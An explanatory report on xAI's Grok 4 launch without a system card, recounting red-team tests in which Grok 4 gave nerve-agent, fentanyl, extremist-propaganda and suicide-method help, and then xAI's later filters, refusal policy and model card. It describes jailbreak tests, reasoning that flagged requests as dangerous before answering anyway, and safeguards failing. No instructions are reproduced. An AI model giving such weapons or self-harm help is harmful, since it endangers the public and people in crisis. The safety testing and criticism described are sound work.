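# Grok 4's guidance on chemical weapons and other harms after its launch without a system card

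## Grok 4's launch in July 2025 and the missing safety report

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a large language model, on 9 July 2025 without a system card, which is a developer's public report on how it tested a model for dangers and what safeguards the model has. By then the leading AI companies usually issued such a report with each major model. Within days a pseudonymous tester reported that Grok 4 answered plain requests for help with chemical weapons and other serious harms, and safety researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly criticised xAI. The company added filters later that month and published a system card, which it calls a model card, in August.

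### xAI, Grok and the launch

xAI sold Grok from the beginning as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised a system "intended to answer almost anything", including "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. By the time of Grok 3, in February 2025, the pitch was "maximally truth-seeking" and the product had an "Unhinged Mode", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The tester who wrote *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) took "unfiltered" to be the company's standing sales claim.

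xAI's marketing alone is poor evidence of how the company meant Grok to respond when someone asked about weapons. A chatbot can be rude or politically blunt and still decline to help with a nerve agent, and xAI maintained that it wanted Grok to refuse such requests. In its draft Risk Management Framework (2025), which sets out its policy on severe risks, the company wrote that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse.

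Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream late on a Wednesday night. He first called it smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline, then "Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute later better than that, according to Axios in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. He also claimed perfect scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, according to Scientific American in *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. xAI called it "the most intelligent model in the world" in its launch post, *Grok 4* (2025).

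Test results in July 2025 gave the boast some support. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scored the model 73 on its combined index, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools such as web search, ahead of Gemini's 21.6 and o3's 21. With tools the lead was wider, at 38.6 percent against Gemini's 26.9 and o3's 24.9. These leads are narrow to moderate, but they put Grok 4 among the most capable systems then on sale, and developers had said they would report on safety for models of that class.

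Grok 4 was cheap to access. A subscription cost $30 a month, and developers could connect their own programs to the model for $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A $300 monthly subscription included Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents on one problem.

The day before the launch, Grok's public account on the social network X posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody mentioned this during the livestream. It was a separate failure because, as thezvi noted in *No, Grok, No*, Grok 4 was not yet out and users saw nothing similar in the private chatbot.

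Willison noted the day after the launch that the model card was missing. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked xAI whether a card existed or would be published, and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The known gap in July was therefore the lack of published results, so outsiders could not tell how good the tests were or what xAI had concluded from them.

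### What a system card is for

In July 2023, the US government obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies that briefly specified what a release report should contain. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the report should cover the safety evaluations the developer ran, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them. It should also cover serious limits on the model's performance, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people try to make the safeguards fail.

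That list includes two different measurements, one of which is of the model's knowledge. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate science as well as weapons work, so a high score doesn't prove wrongdoing. One example in xAI's draft framework is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own subfields, while the best language model of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. A model with a score like that could be useful to a vaccine laboratory and, in principle, to someone with worse intentions.

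The other measurement is the answer rate, the share of requests the model should decline that it answers in testing. Lower is better. The two measurements have to be read together, because a model with little knowledge can have a high answer rate and do little damage, while a very knowledgeable one needs strong safeguards. A system card lets outsiders see whether the developer matched the safeguards to the model's knowledge. The card is obviously limited as evidence, since the developer picks the tests and reports on its own product, but it makes claims that others can try to reproduce. Grok 4 launched without a card, so there were no such claims to check.

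### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to decline requests. In refusal training, developers then train it further on examples of harmful requests and suitable replies until it declines to answer such requests, including new ones.

Developers can also write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Changing it requires no retraining, so it is well suited to urgent fixes, but it is also easy to get wrong. In February 2025, users found that Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that xAI's engineering lead, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had made the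 change without asking anyone.

An input filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks each request and blocks dangerous ones before the model answers. The simplest filters look for particular words, while better ones are trained to recognise a dangerous topic however the user phrases it. An output filter checks the model's replies in the same way. All of these are called "safeguards", and critics often call them "guardrails".

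What a harmful answer shows about a model's safeguards depends on how the tester got it. If the tester simply asked, no safeguard operated on that request. The tester may instead have used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse, for instance by wrapping the question in a fiction or disguising its key terms. A successful jailbreak shows that somebody found a way round the safeguards, and how alarming that is depends on how much skill and patience it took. A screenshot of an answer does not establish that the answer is correct. A chatbot can produce fluent chemistry that would fail in a laboratory, and it takes an expert to tell.

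### What xAI had promised

xAI was not a party to the White House commitments of July 2023. The seven companies that made them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The reporting pledge covered only models more powerful overall than anything already released. If Musk's own description was right, Grok 4 was just such a model, but xAI had not signed.

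xAI did sign the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with fifteen other companies at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Hendrycks, as xAI's safety adviser, welcoming the commitments as a sign that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards".

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the wording that critics would later rely on. The signatories affirm a list of current best practices, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They undertake to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of that and the other undertakings. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk,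 or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, companies should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The text does not mention a system card or set a deadline for reporting on a given model. xAI could fairly have used the exception to withhold, for example, detailed results on chemical weapons. Using it to withhold everything is much harder to justify, since a would-be attacker gains little from learning that tests took place or what general kinds of safeguard exist. On a natural reading, xAI had not done what it pledged by the time Grok 4 went on sale. Because there was no deadline, xAI could have answered that a report was on the way, but it did not say so when Nolan asked.

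The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. xAI produced its draft Risk Management Framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the meeting. The draft covers malicious use and loss of control over AI systems. Its section on malicious use concentrates on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The draft lists refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs as safeguards that xAI "may potentially" use.

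Much of the document is provisional in this way. xAI intended to test future models before public deployment and to have adequate safeguards in place before general release. It set no firm thresholds. The benchmark table has "X%" in each row, with an example figure beside it. The table covers biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, although xAI names chemical weapons among its concerns. xAI wrote that it "may publish" certain information and would share benchmark results with "relevant audiences" at major releases, which is much weaker than promising a public system card.

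It is also doubtful that the draft applied to Grok 4. In February 2025, xAI limited it to models "not currently in development." According to the launch post, Grok 4's training method came from trends xAI noticed while building the reasoning version of Grok 3, so xAI might have argued that work on Grok 4 had already begun. There is no sign that it made this argument.

In the draft, xAI made one definite promise, to release an updated version within three months, by 10 May. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* reports that the date passed without a word on the company's official channels, and cites a study by the nonprofit SaferAI that rated xAI's risk management "very weak". A second copy of xAI's draft, dated 20 February 2025, repeats the three-month promise, so the deadline might instead have been 20 May. Grok 4 launched weeks after both dates. xAI's final framework (2025) is dated 20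 August, six months after the draft, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the company for the delay.

### Late and missing reports elsewhere

xAI's competitors had not kept a clean record that spring. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no card for it. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and called it its most capable model yet. On 2 April the company said that a report was "forthcoming", and a week later there was still none, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They added that OpenAI's card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles research reports, had come weeks late, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and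 thin.

Google's lapse was arguably the clearer breach of a promise, since Google had signed both the 2023 and the 2024 commitments. But it had said that a report was coming, and it eventually published one. OpenAI's excuse is open to dispute, but xAI could hardly have used it for a model that it advertised as the most intelligent in the world. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* pointed out that the rivals also had a history of reporting on their strongest models. xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without public safety results too, so readers had no previous card from which to guess how it had tested Grok 4.

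### The warning from Grok 3

xAI had reason to expect problems with chemical weapons. In late February 2025, about a week after Grok 3 came out, the software entrepreneur Linus Ekenstam wrote on X that the model was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making them, with a list of suppliers. The Daily Dot's *'Turn it off'* collected similar complaints from other users about drugs, 3D-printed firearms and, in another case, chemical weapons. Ekenstam said that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to have the material taken down or the model switched off. Another user said he was going public because the Grok team was ignoring his messages.

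These reports are weaker evidence than they sound. They mix plain requests with at least one admitted jailbreak, and neither the Daily Dot nor VentureBeat cited a chemist who had checked whether the instructions would work. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the episode as harm that had already occurred, on the grounds that Grok produced the instructions and a developer showed them in public. It identifies nobody who used them.

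xAI's reaction is more telling, because it suggests that the company took the complaint seriously. After the outcry Ekenstam reported that xAI had added safeguards and that the "triggers now seem to be working", though it was "still possible to work around some of it". So more than four months before Grok 4 went on sale, xAI had heard in public that its chatbot would discuss making chemical weapons, and had responded with a partial fix. Without a system card for either model, nobody outside the company could know whether that fix, or anything better, had carried over to Grok 4.

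## What testers reported in July 2025 and how researchers responded

Most of what the public learned that July about Grok 4 and chemical weapons came from Eleventhsavi0r, a pseudonymous reader of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Eleventhsavi0r opened an account there to publish *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, which describes tests on 10 and 11 July 2025, the two days after the launch. Reporters covered the post within a week.

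### The seven requests

Eleventhsavi0r wanted to see how Grok 4 would respond without a jailbreak, and so avoided role-play, social engineering and gradual escalation from innocent questions. Some requests included a weak claim of educational purpose, and the most elaborate also told the model to disregard other instructions, which is technically a jailbreak, though a very crude one.

When asked about nerve agents, Grok 4 gave several pages of detailed instructions for making tabun and a similarly thorough answer on VX. The author noted that Grok 3 had done the same under some conditions, but found it more frightening to get such answers from a stronger model with so little effort. Grok 4 also gave full instructions in response to a request about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

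When Eleventhsavi0r asked for extremist propaganda in Arabic, Grok 4 wrote a long text that called for terrorism and genocide and named specific cities as targets. Grok 3 would usually do this too. This result is the easiest to assess because the text itself is the harmful product, and checking it requires no knowledge of chemistry.

The author called the answer on nuclear weapons "not very actionable" and probably the least severe of the set, since ordinary people cannot get weapons-grade plutonium. Grok 4 would also help with growing plague bacteria. Its visible reasoning in that case had almost nothing to do with the request and included a search of X for xAI's own announcements.

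The request about suicide was indirect, but Grok 4 treated it as a request for methods and gave step-by-step instructions. The author would have wanted a compassionate reply. In the comments below the post, Eleventhsavi0r called self-harm the most serious problem because a vulnerable person could get such an answer with no effort. That seems right to me as a ranking of near-term danger, because the practical obstacles that stop an amateur from making a nerve agent don't protect a person in crisis.

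Eleventhsavi0r did not test malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. Eleventhsavi0r still predicted in the post that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from helping a skilled person with advanced biological weapons, but this was a guess.

### How reliable the post is

Eleventhsavi0r's post describes successes but does not give the number of attempts or refusals, so readers cannot calculate how often Grok 4 answered. The author also seems to have used some trial and error with the wording, saying in a comment that another self-harm example, posted on X, came from trying to find a short request that would work as the first message of a conversation.

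Eleventhsavi0r responsibly withheld the full instructions, but this meant that readers could not have the chemistry checked. Eleventhsavi0r claimed no expertise in chemistry and no interest in what the answers contained. The post called them "expert-level guidance" on the strength of Musk's boast about doctoral ability in every field. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, pointed out that a terrorist group would need a model with advanced scientific knowledge to help it synthesize chemical weapons. The July tests showed that Grok 4 would answer, but not how much scientific knowledge it had. No one reported a check by specialists in July 2025, though specialists did comment on Grok's answers when the British broadcaster LBC ran its own test in early 2026, according to Henrys in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*.

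Grok 4 could also search the web, and the post describes it researching tabun before it answered, so some of the material may have come from public pages. In his weekly newsletter, *AI #125*, thezvi dismissed the objection that anyone could find all this on Google. He argued that the lack of any check on suicide requests would get someone killed unless xAI fixed it quickly. This answers the objection well for suicide. For nerve agents, the strength of the objection depends largely on whether Grok 4 made scattered material more usable than the original pages, which only an expert who read the answers could judge.

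Press accounts of the plague test differ from the post. *Grok 4 passes Claude, DeepSeek in LLM rankings despite safety concerns* (Creative Collaboration, 2025), a copy of a Mashable article, reports that Grok 4 was willing to help but could not find enough information. Eleventhsavi0r's description mentions the willingness and the irrelevant reasoning but does not mention a failure to find information. The reporter may have relied on the model's output, parts of which Eleventhsavi0r quoted. If Mashable was right, the plague test is evidence of very little beyond Grok 4's failure to refuse.

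### Whether Grok 4 could have refused

Grok 4 shows users a summary of its reasoning before the answer. When asked about tabun, it described the request as "dangerous and illegal" in the summary, then answered anyway. Much the same happened with nuclear weapons. Eleventhsavi0r found this pattern especially alarming and concluded that Grok 4 could recognise a harmful request, so the fault lay in whatever should have made it refuse.

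The summaries are decent evidence for the first half of that, but they condense the reasoning, and a model can produce the word "dangerous" without tending to act on it. The plague test doesn't fit the pattern because the reasoning there was off topic. The educational excuse may also have led the model to answer in some cases, although a safeguard that fails against such a weak excuse is hardly working.

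The security company SplxAI provided better evidence in *Grok 4 Without Guardrails*, published on 14 July 2025. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface, first with no system prompt and then with a short one like those an ordinary software company might write. On SplxAI's safety scale, where 100 is best, Grok 4 scored 0.42 without the prompt and 98.81 with it. The score rose to 100 after SplxAI strengthened the prompt with its own software. OpenAI's older GPT-4o also scored poorly with no prompt, at 18.04.

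If a few lines of instruction can change the results that much, Grok 4 was able to refuse and nobody had made it do so by default. The results call for caution, though, because SplxAI wrote its system prompt for a finance chatbot, and a chatbot told to stick to finance may refuse a question about explosives simply because it is off topic. SplxAI's scenarios were also attacks, whereas Eleventhsavi0r mostly just asked. SplxAI's featured example used a jailbreak that had circulated for over a year, and the company sells the software that produced the perfect score. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* notes that the results appeared on the day xAI announced that Grok would be available to the US federal government.

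A second company's test casts some doubt on the claim that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards. Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch*, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered on 23 July, describes how staff sent the model three sets of 100 prompts and scored the replies by hand. Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 90 percent of the jailbreaks, but to only 15 percent of overtly malicious plain requests and 11 percent of milder ones. Holistic AI sells AI oversight services, so it had no obvious reason to make the model look safer than it was.

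Grok 4 handled most of Holistic AI's plain requests safely. If it had answered each of Eleventhsavi0r's seven requests with a probability of 15 percent, independently of the others, the chance of it answering all seven would have been about two in a million. The two tests must therefore have differed in some way. Holistic AI gives hate speech, violence and fraud as examples of its malicious requests, and xAI may have trained Grok 4 to refuse those more thoroughly than requests about nerve agents. Eleventhsavi0r's excuses may have helped, or Eleventhsavi0r may have left out requests that failed. The consumer chatbot and the developers' version may also have behaved differently. Under any of these explanations, the individual findings can be correct, but the post's title is too sweeping.

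Neither company reported repeating the nerve-agent requests. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* credits the tabun and VX findings to "safety testers", in the plural, but does not identify a second test. The Mashable article likewise mentions several users but describes only Eleventhsavi0r's work.

### The filters of mid-July

By 15 July xAI had apparently begun to block some requests. In an update to the post, Eleventhsavi0r described "rudimentary keyword-based classifiers" that filtered inputs, and understood them to cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. The filters stopped none of the methods in the post. The next day Eleventhsavi0r spoke briefly with Vincent Stark of xAI's safety staff and passed on further findings, but saw no additional safeguards afterwards.

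Eleventhsavi0r also wrote in a comment, without citing a source, that xAI had not intended Grok 4 to behave this way and that the classifiers meant to catch such requests worked poorly. If this is correct, it helps explain the odd reasoning summaries. A developer that relies on a separate filter has less need to train the model itself to refuse, so when the filter fails, the user gets whatever the model produces.

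The timing of the filters and the choice of topics suggest that xAI took the complaints seriously. But the description of the filters comes from the same tester as the original findings, so it is weaker corroboration than it appears. xAI's public statement about fixes concerned other faults. Nolan reported that the company had changed Grok 4's system prompt because the model searched the web for its own surname and returned "MechaHitler", and because it looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Mashable's remark that xAI had dealt with "problematic responses" may refer to those changes, not to weapons.

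Filters can also block too much. When LessWrong's moderators ran Eleventhsavi0r's post through an OpenAI model to check for spam, as part of their routine check on new users, OpenAI's system rejected the text as a possible breach of its usage policy.

### Criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 15 July Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a thread on X, which thezvi reproduced. Barak considered the MechaHitler affair the smallest of the problems. xAI had published no system card or safety test results, and he could not tell whether it had given Grok 4 any safety training. The model offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He also objected to xAI's new "companions", animated characters for users to talk to, which he thought would worsen emotional dependence on chatbots.

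Barak did not describe any tests of his own. The three kinds of harmful advice he listed all appear in Eleventhsavi0r's post, and he may have taken them from there, so his thread should not count as a second confirmation. His complaint about the system card did not depend on testing, since xAI had plainly not published one. He somewhat overstated how well every other leading developer reported on its models, since Google and OpenAI itself had late and missing cards that spring.

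Barak also compared Grok 4 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. He wrote that R1 was easy to jailbreak but at least sometimes required a jailbreak, and that DeepSeek had released its model openly, which xAI had not done with Grok 4. According to Holistic AI's figures, Grok 4 also sometimes required a jailbreak. The comparison still reflects poorly on Grok 4, because DeepSeek was not known for strong safeguards.

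Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to post because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition" and he did not want Grok to fail. Although readers could not verify his motives, they could check his main charge independently. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that he too was concerned when companies failed to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests.

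Two days after Barak's thread, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with the kind of report he had found missing at xAI. According to Transformer, OpenAI had no definitive proof that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated its stronger safeguards as a precaution, including closer scrutiny of every prompt about biology. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them before release. The launch gave OpenAI a commercial interest in the comparison, and it also showed that a developer could do what Barak was asking for.

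Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch without documentation "reckless" and a break with the best practices of other major developers. He conceded that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have issues", but said those companies at least did something to assess safety before release and document their findings, while xAI did not. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"*, mentions only Google and OpenAI in reporting this concession, but Marks named Anthropic first in the wording TechCrunch quotes.

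Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, disputed part of this. According to Al-Sibai, he wrote on X that it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He had an interest in the matter, but he was also in a better position than the critics to know. If he was right, xAI had done more than Marks suggested, though Marks's point that it had documented nothing in public still held. Marks himself allowed for unpublished tests. Nolan quotes him wondering which ones xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

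Hendrycks's reply also did not answer Barak's question about safety training, since a developer can test what a model knows without finding out how often it refuses. The unpublished scores still mattered, because high ones in chemistry would have made Eleventhsavi0r's findings considerably more worrying, and low ones would have supported the view that the nerve-agent answers were mostly fluent text.

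## The safeguards and model card of August 2025

On 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and the final version of its Risk Management Framework. The card included the biology and chemistry scores that had been missing in July, and they were high. Because xAI had added safeguards, it nevertheless concluded that Grok 4 presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". A week later, an outside critic reported that the model was still answering direct requests about a nerve agent.

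### The refusal test

To measure how readily Grok 4 would help with serious crimes, xAI wrote a broad set of requests that showed clear intent to commit offences against people, property or society. The set included thousands of queries across English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, and another model graded whether Grok 4 correctly refused each one.

xAI ran the test in three settings. In the standard setting Grok 4 received only the harmful request. In the second, xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message. In the third, it put the jailbreak in the system prompt, where developers who connect their own programs to Grok 4 can write instructions. Users of the web version can't do that, so xAI skipped the third setting there. The developers' version had an answer rate of 0.00 in the first two settings and 0.01 in the third. The web version scored 0.00 in the standard setting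 and 0.01 with a jailbreak. At worst, then, Grok 4 answered about one harmful request in a hundred.

xAI rounded the figures to two decimals, so 14 answers in a set of 3,000 queries would still appear as 0.00. If every request came in all six languages, those 3,000 queries would contain only 500 different requests. xAI also gave a single average for all crimes, so good results on some could hide a weakness on chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which reused the test a month later, begins its list of crimes with child sexual abuse material, which most developers train models very thoroughly to refuse.

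Grok 4 did noticeably worse on AgentHarm, a public test of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. *AgentHarm* (2024) introduced the test because attackers may increasingly want a model to act for them as well as inform them. Without any jailbreak, the developers' version of Grok 4 had an answer rate of 0.14, or about one harmful task in seven. xAI wrote that "a similar result holds for agents", which is fair if it meant that the system prompt helped there too, but 0.14 is much higher than 0.01. xAI left out the results with jailbreaks, although AgentHarm includes them. The 0.14 is the worst of the published answer rates and the easiest to check, because outsiders can rerun most of AgentHarm, while xAI kept its own refusal test private.

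### The refusal policy and the filters

xAI credited the low answer rates mainly to the system prompt. It had written a basic refusal policy that tells Grok 4 to decline requests showing clear intent to do something that threatens severe, imminent harm to others, with particular emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. According to xAI, the model visibly reasoned through this policy and refused far more harmful requests as a result. Adding a warning about jailbreaks made those much less successful as well. xAI published no answer rates without the system prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown, though SplxAI had found a very large effect of the same kind in July.

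One weakness of such instructions is that a user's message can compete with them. Wyatt Walls, who had tried similar prompts on other models, published the new instructions after xAI changed them. As quoted in thezvi's *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), Walls expected them to make jailbreaking materially harder and deter many people, but not to stop anyone good at it. The newsletter also reproduces a post that appears to show the instructions failing after one more message.

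According to xAI, the second safeguard was a set of "model-based" input filters, on both versions of Grok 4, that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. This supports Eleventhsavi0r's account of the July filters, which named all of these topics except child sexual abuse material but described the filters as keyword-based and rudimentary. xAI may have replaced the filters by August, or both descriptions may refer to the same ones.

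xAI also mentioned narrower filters for detailed help with the critical steps of making a biological or chemical weapon. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) there are five such steps, running from planning and evading supply controls to laboratory methods, which the company identified with outside specialists including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. When a conversation touches on one of these topics, the filter is supposed to return a brief message declining to answer.

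The filters were the only specific safeguard that xAI named for requests about suicide, and it published no answer rate for those requests. The refusal policy concerns harm to others, the list of forbidden help that Walls published does not mention self-harm, and the refusal test was about crimes. Eleventhsavi0r had called Grok 4's handling of suicide requests the most serious problem.

### What Grok 4 knew

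xAI removed the safeguards before it measured dual-use capabilities, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Besides the Virology Capabilities Test, it used BioLP-Bench, in which the model has to find a mistake that somebody has planted in a laboratory protocol and explain it in its own words. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons, with separate parts for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The table shows the share of questions that Grok 4 got right, with expert scores where xAI gave them.

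| Test | Developers' version | Web version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.221 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.384 |
| WMDP Biology | 0.87 | 0.88 | not given |
| WMDP Chemistry | 0.83 | 0.85 | not given |

Grok 4's lead over the experts in virology is very large, even though xAI used only the text questions from a test that also includes images and did not say whether the experts' score covers the same questions. The lead on BioLP-Bench is modest. xAI reported only one multiple-choice test for chemistry, the subject of the most alarming July answers, and gave no human score for comparison. It called the chemistry capabilities "strong" on that basis. It did not test nuclear or radiological knowledge, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and closely control the materials.

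A high score on such tests is good evidence that a model has relevant knowledge and can apply it to a written problem, but it does not establish whether a beginner could use the model to make a weapon. Two biology experiments from the same period give some idea of the gap between test scores and practical help to beginners.

In the first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult written and computer-based problems. Some novices had AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

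In the second experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with or without AI models. Their tasks were harmless but resembled the steps of building a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with the models completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The models seemed to help people get further through the procedures, and a pooled analysis estimated that people with the models were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants struggled to get accurate answers for some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

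Neither experiment included Grok or any chemistry, so they don't show how dangerous Grok 4's answers about nerve agents were. But they suggest that scores like those in the table overstate what a beginner could do in a lab. A trained person who has the manual skills and lacks only a piece of knowledge might gain more.

### August's Grok and July's

xAI reported on the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers", with the safeguards in place at the time of writing. The answer rates therefore reveal nothing about how the model behaved on 9 July. xAI did not mention the July tests, nor did it date its own, so the card does not settle whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the launch, as Hendrycks maintained.

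The model card's account of the problem is also misleading. xAI wrote that "previous generations of Grok" had been willing to facilitate serious crime, and that it had then taken measures to correct this. A reader who didn't know what happened in July would take this to mean Grok 3 and earlier, but Grok 4 itself had shown the same willingness that summer. Perhaps xAI counted the July configuration as an earlier generation, but elsewhere in the card it uses "prior generation models" for older models that Grok 4 had surpassed in capability.

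The capability scores are a much better guide to the July model than the answer rates are, because they measure the underlying model without its safeguards and there is no sign that xAI substantially retrained it in between. If it did not, the Grok 4 that described how to make tabun and VX already had the knowledge that xAI considered serious enough to need special filters in August.

### The limit of one answer in twenty

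The draft framework had included example thresholds for benchmark scores. In the final version, xAI replaced these with a commitment to deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from a private set of permitted and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI built with SecureBio. The model card reports a different test, which covers crime in general. xAI published no result for the biology and chemistry test, so the model card's rates of 0.00 and 0.01 do not show that Grok 4 met the limit.

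The limit offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each new wording had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of an answer. Real attempts are not independent, which can weaken the protection further. As Zach Stein-Perlman argued on his site AI Lab Watch, a user who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time, however many other attacks the model resists. He also noted that xAI had not specified whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks.

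xAI made two exceptions to its safeguards. It may let vetted users, such as safety auditors, receive answers that it would otherwise block, and it may allow answers that contain only information already "readily and easily available", for instance through an internet search. The second exception is sensible for textbook science. It also gives xAI considerable room to explain away an embarrassing answer, because the company decides what counts as readily available.

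### Stein-Perlman's check

On 27 August, a week after the card came out, Stein-Perlman (2025) reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Grok 4 did not refuse when he asked it directly how to make sarin, a nerve agent. By early September it refused such requests. His quick tests at that point suggested that xAI was filtering certain words in users' messages, and that the model sometimes refused when it understood what the user wanted.

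This was an informal check by one person, who did not report how many times he asked or whether a chemist had looked at the answer. But xAI had just published an answer rate of zero and announced filters for this subject, and even a few clear failures are significant evidence against such strong claims.

Stein-Perlman was puzzled by the contradiction and suggested that the refusal test might be unrealistic, perhaps consisting only of requests that openly state a wish to do harm. xAI's own description supports him, because xAI used requests that showed clear intent and praised Grok 4 for refusing only where intent was clear. Someone who asks how to make a nerve agent without giving a reason has not declared any intent, and some of Eleventhsavi0r's requests in July had claimed an educational purpose. A model could get a perfect score on xAI's test and still answer all such requests.

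That explains the zero but not why the filters failed to trigger, since they were supposed to act on the topic whatever the user's purpose. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that xAI might have deliberately made its safeguards narrow, but effective within their limits. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's framework, which restricts help with producing the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include sarin. To allow such help, xAI would have had to rely on its exception for readily available information. A more mundane explanation is that the safeguards were late. The new anti-misuse instructions seem to have reached the public system prompt only towards the end of August, so xAI may have described a configuration that many users did not yet have.

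Stein-Perlman's larger complaint was that xAI had reported no red-teaming of its safeguards. The company had tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on a fixed set of requests, whereas a determined person adapts to each refusal. He asked for red-teaming results, or at least specific claims about what the safeguards should block, which outsiders could try to disprove. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI later brought in outsiders to test what its models refuse, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

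xAI had not replied to the critique when Stein-Perlman republished it on AI Lab Watch a week after it first appeared, and he had heard no disagreement from anyone else. The change in Grok 4's behaviour is the nearest thing to an answer. It may have been a response to him or merely the next step in work already under way.

### The deleted evaluator

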